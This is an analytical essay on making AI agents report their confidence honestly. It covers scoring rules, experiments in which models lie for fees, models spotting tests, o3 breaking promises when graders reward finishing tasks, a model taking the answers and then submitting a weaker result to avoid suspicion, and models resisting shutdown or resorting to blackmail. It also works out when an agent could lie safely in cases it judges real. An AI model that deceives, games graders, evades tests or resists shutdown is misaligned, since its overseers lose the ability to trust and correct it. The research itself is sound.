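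The agent has a 0.85 chance of success on an easy task and a 0.15 chance on a hard one. An able agent finds 80 percent of tasks easy, and a less able agent only 20 percent. The agent knows which kind of task it has and reports one of the two probabilities. An honest agent reports the true one, while a strategic agent reports whichever earns it the most in fees over the two rounds. The user does not know whether her agent is honest or whether it is able, and she sees the outcome of a task only if she delegates it.

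Nobody scores the report. The agent collects its fee whether it succeeds or fails, so β is zero and only the prospect of losing the next fee deters it from misreporting.

The second round is the last, so there is no later fee to protect, and every strategic agent gives a high report if that will win it the task. The report can still be useful. If the user thinks honest and strategic agents are equally common, and that able and less able agents are too, then two in three high reports come from easy tasks. Tasks with a high report succeed about 62 percent of the time, just enough for her to delegate. If she thought only 30 percent of agents were honest, the success rate would be 56 percent, and she would do every task herself.

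Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents do not report honestly in equilibrium in either round. If the user believed that they did, she would attribute every failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time. A false report would then not harm the agent's reputation, so a strategic agent would make one.

How much a strategic agent lies in the first round depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. If the user again starts with even beliefs and every strategic agent reports high, a failure after she delegates lowers her probability that the agent is honest from 0.5 to 0.13, and she will not delegate again. If the task succeeds, she will delegate again. Her probability that the agent is able rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while her probability that it is honest falls slightly to 0.46, because strategic agents report high more often than honest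 ones.

Arghal and colleagues call this kind of reputation fragile. An agent with a hard task can earn today's fee by lying, but it then has an 85 percent chance of failing and losing the next fee. It therefore lies on every hard task if it values today's fee more than 0.85 times as much as the next one. This is the trust-against-gain rule with a single future round. A more patient agent lies on only some of its hard tasks, but increasing its patience further does not make it lie less often. In equilibrium, the user forgives failures more often instead.

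Some agents have a reputation good enough that the user will still trust them after a failure. Such an agent lies on every hard task, however patient it is. So the agents that users trust most have the least reason to be honest. At the other extreme, some agents have a reputation so weak that the user would stop delegating to them after a high report even if the task succeeded. Such an agent lies on every hard task only if it values today's fee more than the next one.

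A strategic agent might also understate its chances of success, since the user never sees it fail at a task she keeps for herself. Arghal and colleagues prove that this happens in equilibrium only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. The agent then reports its easy tasks as hard and some of its hard tasks as easy, and the user treats a low report as a better sign of success than a high one.

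### A language model in the agent's place

To see how a language model would play, Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's position for the first round, with a formula in place of a human user. They told the model its true chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, so a false report could not come from poor self-knowledge. They created 100 situations by varying the weight on the first fee and the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability. In each situation, they asked the model about each kind of task 20 times.

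The model reported a high chance of success on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of the easy ones. Its rate of false high reports was at least 50 percent in 75 of the 100 situations.

The researchers' prompt described the model as a strategic agent, told it to maximize its fees, and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore measures how a model lies for money when told to pursue it, and cannot show whether the model would care about fees otherwise. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording, and ranged from 56 to 86 percent across five versions.

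The theory predicts the model's behaviour only roughly. The table gives the share of hard tasks that the model reported as easy, with the predicted share in brackets. The weight is the importance of the first fee, and the weights of the two fees add up to 1.

| Agent's reputation | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.45 | Weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
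| Fragile | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too poor for any report to matter | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

When its reputation was fragile, the model lied more once the first fee had enough weight, as its incentives favored. But it also did this when its reputation was safe, even though it then had no reason to hold back at any weight. The payoffs the model had to predict for each report help explain the pattern. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's estimates of that chance averaged 68 percent. When it had a hard task and its next fee was guaranteed, it expected less than half of that fee.

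When the model's stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. Many of its truthful reports on hard tasks therefore seem to result from misjudging the user rather than from reluctance to lie, and a model that understood the user better would have lied more. However, the model gave its payoffs and its report in the same answer, so the payoffs may partly be a rationalization.

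In another test, Arghal and colleagues had the model judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions, asking each question once plainly and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Extra confidence on correct answers compared with wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or more | 87% | 74% |

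The model's overconfidence nearly doubled, from about 0.10 to 0.19, but only part of the increase came from higher reports. Its answers also got worse in the game, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The loss of information is clearer. A user deciding which answers to trust learned about half as much from the reports in the game as from the plain ones.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose because of the false reports in the original two-round game. If she took them at face value, she would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent lied could recover 29 percent of that loss by being more sceptical. No user could recover the rest, just as no one in the oversight model could tell apart agents that all reported 0.7.

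More capable agents do less harm, but they still do some. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports is better off with no agent unless more than 64 percent of agents are able. Even if all are able, she loses 36 percent of the possible gains.

Because the fee is so small, a modest score would change the agent's choice in the last round. If the agent believes 0.15 but reports 0.85, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.49, and it gains at most 0.10 from the lie. An accuracy weight of 0.21 would therefore make honesty the better choice, provided that the user also tested the tasks she did not delegate.

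### What a clean record proves

A long record of honest reports on routine matters can't show a principal whether its agent is always honest or honest only when nothing important is at stake. Both kinds of agent make the same routine reports, so each report is equally likely whichever kind the agent is. Bayes' rule multiplies the principal's odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1. A principal who starts out 90 percent sure that its agent is always honest will still be 90 percent sure after ten thousand routine reports.

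A record of honest reports shows how good the agent's judgement is and rules out agents that lie at every opportunity. If the agent was honest when a lie would have gained it 5, the record also rules out agents that would have lied for 5. But an agent that would lie only for a gain of at least 9.09, or one that is waiting for a decision worth 50 next month, would have produced the same record.

A proper score makes an agent's record less informative about its motives. The better the score works on small matters, the more alike the two agents look. Sobel's listener could learn from true reports because an enemy would have told some lies along the way, but a large enough reward for scoring well would have kept the enemy honest in those cases too.

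The principal learns more about the agent from reports on important decisions than from reports on small matters. Suppose an agent that is honest only on small matters would have a 10 percent chance of lying and getting caught on each important decision. After 22 such decisions with no lie caught, the odds that the agent is always honest are about ten times what they were. But the principal has to put 22 important decisions at risk to learn this.

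It could instead stage cases that only appear to be important. Say nine in ten apparently important cases are staged, a successful lie in a real one gains the agent 20, and a lie in either kind costs it 9.09 in trust and score. The agent should then lie only if it is more than 45 percent sure that the case is real. Since it starts at 10 percent, it needs a clue that is at least 7.5 times as common in real cases as in staged ones. Without such a clue, it does best to be honest in all of them, including the real ones. (Acting on only a random share of real reports has a similar effect.)

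### Telling tests from real cases

Language models can find such clues at least some of the time. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was how often a model ranked a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below a human baseline of 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

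A score of 0.83 would already be useful to an agent waiting for a real case. If its suspicions followed two bell curves of equal width, one for staged cases and one for real ones, it would find a strong enough clue to lie in about a fifth of the real cases and 1.5 percent of the staged ones. Because staged cases are nine times as common, about two in five of its lies would still be in staged cases. The principal would therefore have a fair chance of catching it early. That chance shrinks as the agent gets better at telling the cases apart, and the models Needham and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

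*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models act differently when they recognize a test. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the amount of this reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to situations a model believes are real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

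An agent that recognizes a real case must still judge whether lying will benefit it. The results of Arghal and colleagues are less worrying on this point, at least for the model they used. They gave it the rules of the game, the user's exact beliefs and as much space as it needed to reason, and it still treated a secure reputation as though one failure could destroy it. A real agent would have to estimate the rules and the user's beliefs for itself. It might underestimate the principal's trust in the same way and stay honest in some cases where lying was safe, or overestimate that trust and lie too early, while the principal could still do something about it.

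## Whether a trained AI model treats the score as an incentive

The language model in Arghal and colleagues' game pursued its fees because the researchers told it to. A principal pays a human expert according to the score, but developers typically use a score to train an AI model, then deploy the model without paying it. Training may never have given the model the goal of scoring well, in which case the score is not an incentive that another goal could outweigh.

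Friedl and colleagues similarly contrast the theory of scoring rules, which takes the agent's wants as fixed and designs rewards around them, with training, which shapes those wants. Training also has to produce honesty that lasts into deployment, where a truthful answer to a user's question usually earns the model no reward.

### Three roles for a score

If a model values the score itself, its accuracy weight β is positive, and another goal can outweigh the score, as in the earlier calculations.

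A model can also learn from a score without valuing it. In reinforcement learning, developers grade a model's outputs and adjust its internal weights to make highly graded outputs more likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which a model assigns a probability to each of several options, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus the option's probability if the option was right, and the negative of that probability if it was wrong. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as minimizing the Brier penalty would. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares also minimizes a squared error, even though the line has no goals.

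Goals can still conflict in such training, but only if they are part of the reward. Suppose the developers reward a model with its Brier score, plus 0.09 whenever it reports at least 0.7. Training will then favour a report of 0.7 for every belief between 0.4 and 0.7, even if the model wants neither the score nor approval. But the score is never traded off in training against a goal that the reward leaves out. How such a goal affects the model's reports depends on which habits earned reward in training and whether they carry over to new situations. Multiplying the whole reward by a thousand does not help, because it is like adjusting the weights in larger steps, and some training algorithms rescale rewards in a way that cancels it.

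A promised payment can be an incentive even for a model that never cared about its training score. It only works if the model wants what the payment would provide and believes the payment will arrive. Even then, another goal can outweigh it, just as one can outweigh an expert's fee.

### Training models to state their confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained language models to give an answer together with a stated confidence r. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on r. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

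p² − (r − p)².

The model's expected score is highest when its reported confidence, r, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. If the model reports honestly, its expected score rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. By contrast, *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that rewarding only correctness will make a model overconfident.

When the event is fixed, a principal can strengthen honesty by giving the score more weight. This can backfire when the agent also chooses the answer being scored. A model that knowingly gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and receives a reward of 0. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt.

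| Chance that its best answer is right | Reward with Brier penalty | Reward with logarithmic penalty | Reward with ten times the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose and report almost no confidence. In this example, doing so is the better choice whenever its best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. The guide says the Brier score removes this incentive because its range is bounded, but the weight on the score also matters. If the Brier penalty is ten times as large, a deliberately wrong answer is better whenever the model is less than 90 percent sure of its best answer.

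The training algorithm can also stop the score from favouring honest reports. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each output's reward with the average for the same prompt and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model believes an event has a probability of 0.6, and half of its reports are 0.6 and half 0.9. The honest reports have the higher expected Brier score, 0.76 against 0.67. But after the division, the inflated reports have an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. Their expected advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training pushes the model towards 0.9.

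Later work extends the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) applies it to distributions over several answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final prediction. The rewards in this line of work combine correctness with a proper score and offer no separate benefit, such as approval for a plan, for reporting higher confidence. They can teach a model to state its confidence accurately when nothing else depends on the answer, but they don't train it to report honestly when approval depends on its report.

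### When the grader makes mistakes

Developers usually cannot observe a model's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly. Friedl and colleagues point out that rewarding true answers can have the same effect. Their example is a football referee who earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. His best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, so he is honest even when he is wrong. Proper scores apply the same reasoning to probabilities instead of plain answers.

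The argument holds only if the reviewer is always right or is wrong only at random. Suppose the reviewer records the wrong outcome in a random tenth of cases. The referee should still make the same calls. But an agent that believes the chance of success is 0.9 now does best to report 0.82, the chance that the reviewer will record a success. A principal who knows the error rate can correct for this.

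Mistakes that the agent can predict do more damage. If a code reviewer always passes programs with tidy comments, an agent that thinks such a program has a 0.3 chance of working maximizes its score by reporting a probability of 1. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the training feedback contains mistakes an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will report what the evaluator would believe, not what the agent itself believes.

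This result concerns idealized agents, but it is stronger than their theorem about perfect feedback, which shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent. It also does not require the agent to have an outside goal, since the agent misreports to earn the higher score.

### Three agents with the same scores

Even with perfect grading, training on a proper score could have at least three results.

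| What the agent has learned | While the principal scores it | When nobody scores it | Can another goal outweigh the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of reporting its beliefs | Honest | Honest, if the habit carries over | No, because the score is not its motive |
| A desire for the score | Honest | Has no reason to be honest | Yes, if it wants anything else |
| Another goal, which good scores protect | Honest until a lie serves the goal better | Reports whatever serves the goal | Yes, once the goal no longer needs good scores |

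*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model a "reward-seeker" if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker is terminal if it wants the reward for its own sake, and instrumental if it wants it in order to protect something else, for example by avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds some related motives. A model might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward, or want reinforcement for each individual action instead of a high reward for the whole task.

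An agent that wants only its score can still fail the no-stake condition, because the score can give it a stake in the outcome. If approved updates bring the agent more tasks, and more tasks bring more reward, it has a reason to want approval. It could also get a perfect Brier score without forecasting anything if it controlled the record of what happened. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeker may try to seize the reward process.

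Training scores may not distinguish these agents, because all three can give the same reports and earn the same reward. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding training cases in which it leads to behaviour they don't want. In the software update example, they could add cases where an inflated report would win approval, and reward honesty there. But an agent that seeks the score would work out what the developers reward in the new cases and be honest in those too. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason reward-seeking may be hard to remove. The agents would behave differently if they believed that nobody was scoring them, but developers can use reward to correct that difference only in cases they score.

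### Which habits training spreads

If several kinds of agent would score equally well, the kind that training produces depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a rule from population genetics. In each batch of training, a behaviour spreads in proportion to how common it already is, multiplied by its average advantage in reward. The Beam team fitted one constant on a single training run, then applied a version of the rule to the reward itself. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs.

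Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a similar result, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. They show that training can spread a trait that the reward does not target if the trait tends to occur in highly rewarded outputs. Their estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

Training removes small exaggerations more slowly than large ones. Suppose half of a model's reports are honest and half are too high by 0.3. The inflated reports score 0.09 less on average, so training steadily removes them. If they are too high by only 0.01, they score 0.0001 less, and training removes them 900 times more slowly when its adjustments are proportional to the difference in reward. An exaggeration of 0.01 could even spread if it came with an assertive style that raised some other part of the reward by 0.001, ten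 times the loss.

Training in varied environments may favour the desire for reward over narrower habits. Suppose a model occasionally considers what the grader wants, which raises its reward in every environment, and also has habits that each help in only one. With ten equally common environments, the general habit gets ten times as much reinforcement as each narrow one. Training that makes the general habit 148 times as common, relative to outputs with none of these habits, makes each narrow habit only 1.65 times as common. If the general habit started out 50 times rarer than a narrow one, it would end up almost twice as common. With a single environment, both would grow at the same rate, and the general habit would remain 50 times rarer.

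*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is a tendency and does not imply that every model trained on many tasks will seek a high score.

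### What OpenAI's o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

To test whether a model treats its grader's score as an incentive, researchers can change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

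The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They used documents because a model that was simply told what the grader rewards might not believe it, or might recognize a test. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The first copy should therefore be more honest than the second if the model follows its developers, and less honest if it follows the grader.

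In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so by default it behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

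The team also checked whether training had simply made the model more obedient to everyone. On 14 coding tasks, they tested whose preference the model followed when graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law conflicted over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model generally became more likely to side with the grader, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

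Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a known motive by applying it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned less from the training.

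These results are strong evidence that a trained model can treat a grade as an incentive, at least on tasks like these. They do not show whether safety training would remove the effect, or whether the late version of o3 pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also do not show how much Brier score the model would give up for a benefit of a given size, because it chose only between keeping and breaking a promise.

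A model may also pursue good grades only on tasks that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them broken or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On other tasks, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things if the researchers said they would grade it and made the grader clearly visible. If a principal introduces a score to encourage honesty, a model like this might start looking for ways to game it.

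There is also evidence that training can produce broader good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained a model on realistic conversations designed to reward traits such as truthfulness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks and was less affected by manipulative prompts. A general habit of honesty would explain these results, but benchmarks are scored too, so a model that treats the score as an incentive could also do well on many of them.

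### Paying a model to reveal what it wants

If a model wants something other than its score, the principal could offer it that instead. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much hope of taking over. In its fictional scenario, one such system never attempts a takeover, so the developers never learn that it is misaligned, and a more capable successor later takes over. The developers might have prevented this by making a deal with the weaker system, giving it something it wanted in return for revealing its goals or doing useful safety work.

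Whether a finite offer is enough depends on the model's goals. Suppose a model estimates that it has a 2 percent chance of achieving all its goals if it stays silent, and a 50 percent chance of receiving the company's promised payment if it speaks up. If its goals are modest, the payment might be worth 90 percent as much to it as complete success. Speaking up is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to it, and silence only 0.02. The model should accept the deal, and would keep accepting it until its chance of success by staying silent reached 45 percent.

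*Making deals with early schemers* acknowledges that powerful systems with scope-sensitive goals are an obvious problem. Such a system always values more resources over fewer, for example valuing twice as many about twice as much. With the same two probabilities, it would need to be offered more than 4 percent of everything it could hope to gain. If that were control over most of the world's resources, no company could credibly promise a large enough share. If its chance of success rose to 30 percent, it would need 60 percent of the total, and above 50 percent it would refuse even the whole total.

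Some goals make a model difficult to influence with rewards, however large. If a model wants only a high reward on its current task, promising it a reward next year would not motivate it, although a small one now might. A model that wants its successors to share its values would lose by confessing if the developers then removed those values. To persuade it to confess, they would have to let some of its influence survive, which may be what they want to prevent.

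The offer can also attract false confessions, because if a company pays for any admission of hidden goals, a model with none has a reason to invent some. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, but notes that a misaligned model may be unable to provide evidence that would convince sceptics.

It may also be hard to convince the model that the offer is genuine. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AI systems see. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and drafts a policy on when companies will tell them the truth. Staging important-looking cases to catch dishonest agents makes offers less credible, because the more often a principal does this, the more reason a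 model has to suspect that an offer of payment is another test. Even the modest version of the model in the example would refuse if it gave the promise only a 2 percent chance of being kept.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that the company can complete soon and that the model can verify, rather than promises that take years to keep. Such deals are more believable, but they limit what the company can offer, so they help mainly with models that have modest or short-term goals.

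### Stakes that models have without prompting

Researchers know little about what models want when no one has given them a goal. The clearest evidence concerns grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A model could be aware of a grader without wanting its approval, but the o3 results suggest that a model can have both the awareness and the desire.

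Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid detection, a trade that a stake in the outcome can produce. However, this is a single documented case, and a model that cared only about its score could have done the same so its result wouldn't be thrown out.

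Other experiments test whether models try to preserve themselves. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes a study by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which AI agents learned that they were about to be shut down and could respond with blackmail, spying or data theft. The average rate of misaligned behaviour was 54 percent for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and 68 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, and the models often cited self-preservation in their reasoning. After the researchers trained them on documents explaining their intended values, followed by examples of good behaviour, the rates fell to 7 and 5 percent. If the models had a stake in their own survival, training could largely remove or suppress it. The scenarios also centred on a threat of shutdown, so they are weak evidence of what motivates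 a model in routine work.

None of these experiments measured the ratio γ/β for a probability report. In a direct test, researchers would ask a model how likely its own plan is to work, score the answer with a Brier score, and approve the plan only if the reported probability reached a stated threshold. They would not tell the model to want approval. To separate exaggeration from ordinary overconfidence, they would compare these reports with the model's reports on similar plans whose approval did not depend on the number. If the threshold created a gap in the reports just below it, the size of that gap would give an estimate of γ/β, as in the oversight model.

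## Paying the agent for what honesty costs it

A principal who knew how much approval was worth to the agent could go beyond raising the approval threshold and charge the agent for approval. Boutilier worked out how to set the charge. Under a compensation rule, the principal pays the agent a proper score minus whatever the agent gains from the decision its report leads to.

Let S(r, x) be the proper score for a report r when the outcome is x, in units of value to the agent, so that it already includes β. Let d(r) be the principal's decision after a report of r, and let b(d, x) be what the agent gains from decision d when the outcome is x. The rule pays

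C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d(r), x).

The agent gets this payment and also the benefit of the decision, so its total is

S(r, x) − b(d(r), x) + b(d(r), x) = S(r, x).

If the payment is a proper score minus the agent's benefit, the stake cancels and the agent faces an ordinary proper score. Boutilier's theorem shows that no other kind of payment makes honesty the best choice whatever the agent believes. If one did, the agent's total (payment plus benefit) would by definition be a proper score, so the payment would have to equal that score minus the benefit.

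If the agent's benefit depends on the outcome, the deduction must too. In an example from the published version of Boutilier's paper, a company asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell well. If the company develops the product, she gains influence if it succeeds and loses influence if it fails. Suppose these effects are worth 10 and −5 to her. The company should then deduct 10 from her score after a success and add 5 after a failure.

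### The mayor and the forecaster

Suppose the mayor from Boutilier's other example moves her ceremony from the park to the banquet hall if the forecaster reports at least a 0.7 chance of rain. The move is worth 9 to the forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner. The mayor pays him according to a Brier score with β = 100.

If he believes the chance of rain is 0.6, an honest report earns him 76 on average. A report of 0.7 earns him 75 plus the 9, so he exaggerates. If the mayor deducts 9 whenever she moves the ceremony indoors, the false report leaves him with 75, so he does better to report 0.6.

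| Deduction for moving indoors | Stake that remains | Beliefs he misreports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.4 to 0.7, reported as 0.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 to 0.7, reported as 0.7 |
| 9 | 0 | None |
| 13 | −4 | 0.7 to 0.9, reported as just under 0.7 |

If the deduction is too small, the forecaster still has some incentive to overstate the chance of rain, and if it is too large, he has an incentive to understate it. With a deduction of 13, for example, he loses 4 overall when the ceremony moves indoors, so he understates the chance of rain to keep it in the park.

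With the right deduction, the score no longer has to outweigh the stake. The mayor could cut β from 100 to 1 and honesty would still be the forecaster's best choice, though he would lose very little by lying. She also doesn't have to tell him her threshold in advance. She can promise to deduct 9 if she holds the ceremony indoors, and he only needs to be able to check afterwards where she held it.

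### When the principal is slightly wrong about the stake

A principal will rarely know the agent's benefits exactly. Boutilier supposes that it knows each one to within a range of width δ. In the worst case, the principal underestimates by δ the agent's benefit from the decision a lie would bring about, and overestimates by δ its benefit from the decision an honest report would bring about. The agent can then gain up to 2δ by lying. If the principal always picks its estimate from the same point in each range, such as the lower end, this limit falls to δ.

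Under the Brier score, a gain of δ can offset the penalty for an exaggeration of at most √(δ/β). Suppose the mayor knows that the forecaster's benefit is between 5 and 9. If she deducts 5 and the true benefit is 9, δ is 4 and he can exaggerate by up to 0.2. If she deducts 7, she is wrong by at most 2 in either direction, and the largest misreport falls to about 0.14.

Boutilier also derives a version of the limit that shrinks in proportion to δ rather than √δ. This version requires a proportional penalty, which no proper score can impose at every belief, but the earlier side bet comes close at the threshold. Under that bet, a forecaster who reports at least 0.7 also wins 30 if it rains and loses 70 if it doesn't. If the mayor deducts 5 instead of 9, the forecaster exaggerates only when his belief is above about 0.66.

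The mayor's loss is limited too. Suppose the hall is 10 units worse for her than the park for every 0.1 the chance of rain is below 0.7. Her worst mistake then loses her 20 units with the plain Brier score and about 4 with the side bet.

These limits depend on the absolute size of the error, not on its percentage of the stake. If the mayor estimates a stake of 9 to within 1 percent, the forecaster exaggerates by at most 0.03. But if the stake is a million, a 1 percent error is 10,000 units. With β = 100, a forecaster who is certain it will stay dry would report a 0.7 probability of rain to gain that much. To keep the forecaster's exaggerations below 0.2, the mayor would have to raise β to 250,000.

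### What the agent must be willing to accept

A rule that makes the honest report the agent's best one may still leave the agent better off saying nothing. Suppose the hall's owner has promised the forecaster 900 instead of 9. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.8, his honest report earns an average score of 84. The mayor then deducts 900, so on average he has to pay her 816.

Boutilier sets two conditions for taking part. Weak participation requires that an honest agent never expects to pay the principal. Strong participation requires that an honest agent does at least as well as it would if it stayed silent and the principal chose the agent's favourite decision. The forecaster gets a total of between 75 and 100 for an honest report, but he can get 900 by saying nothing if he expects the mayor to move indoors without a forecast.

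The mayor can satisfy both conditions by adding 825 to every payment. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5, she keeps the ceremony in the park and pays him 900 on average. If he honestly reports 0.8, she moves it indoors and pays him 9. In effect, she matches the hall owner's bribe whenever honesty would lose him the money.

In general, strong participation can require paying the agent as much as its largest utility gap, the most it could gain in any outcome from one decision instead of another. Boutilier notes that such payments are not worthwhile if the agent's stake is as large as the principal's. A principal should therefore prefer experts whose interests are close to its own, experts with little at stake, or experts it can compel to answer. Consulting several experts in turn through a market does not spread the cost, because the subsidy generally grows in proportion to their number.

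Unlike the mayor, an AI developer can refuse any plan that comes without a report, so an agent that wants approval gains nothing by staying silent. The developer then doesn't have to pay the agent for refusals. It still has to charge for approvals, and the agent must have something to lose that it values as much as the approval.

Compensation allows a small score to keep an agent honest, but only if the principal can match the agent's stake in some other way, which is difficult when the stake is very large. If approval is worth a million to the agent and the principal can take away at most 1,000, a stake of 999,000 remains. The principal could instead pay the agent for refusals, but the payment would have to be worth a million.

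### Can a principal charge an AI agent?

The principal has to know the agent's stake to set the deduction. Boutilier considers this a mild requirement within a company, since a chief strategy officer would normally have a rough idea of what a project is worth to the division head proposing it. Nobody knows even roughly what approval is worth to an AI agent.

The mayor cannot rely on the forecaster to report his own stake truthfully. If she deducts whatever he says the hall is worth to him, he saves 4 by saying 5 instead of 9. If she instead pays him the amount he states when the ceremony stays in the park, he has a reason to say 20. According to preliminary results that Boutilier obtained with Tuomas Sandholm, a principal who always makes the decision that is best for itself cannot in general get truthful answers about both the forecast and the stake.

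Inferring the stake from behaviour is also risky. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

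These models are old now, but the experiment shows how easily a principal could misjudge a stake. A principal who saw only the first result might conclude that the models highly valued continuing to run, when most of them may have been trying to finish the task. If the principal then deducted a large amount for decisions that kept a model running, the deduction could give the model a reason to bias its reports in the opposite direction, as the deduction of 13 did for the forecaster.

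The agent must also value the deduction as much as the principal assumes. If the principal takes 9 units of computing time and the agent values them at only 4.5, half of the stake remains. During training, developers can remove a benefit they wrote into the reward, such as the earlier bonus of 0.09 for reporting at least 0.7. But this does not remove a goal outside the reward.

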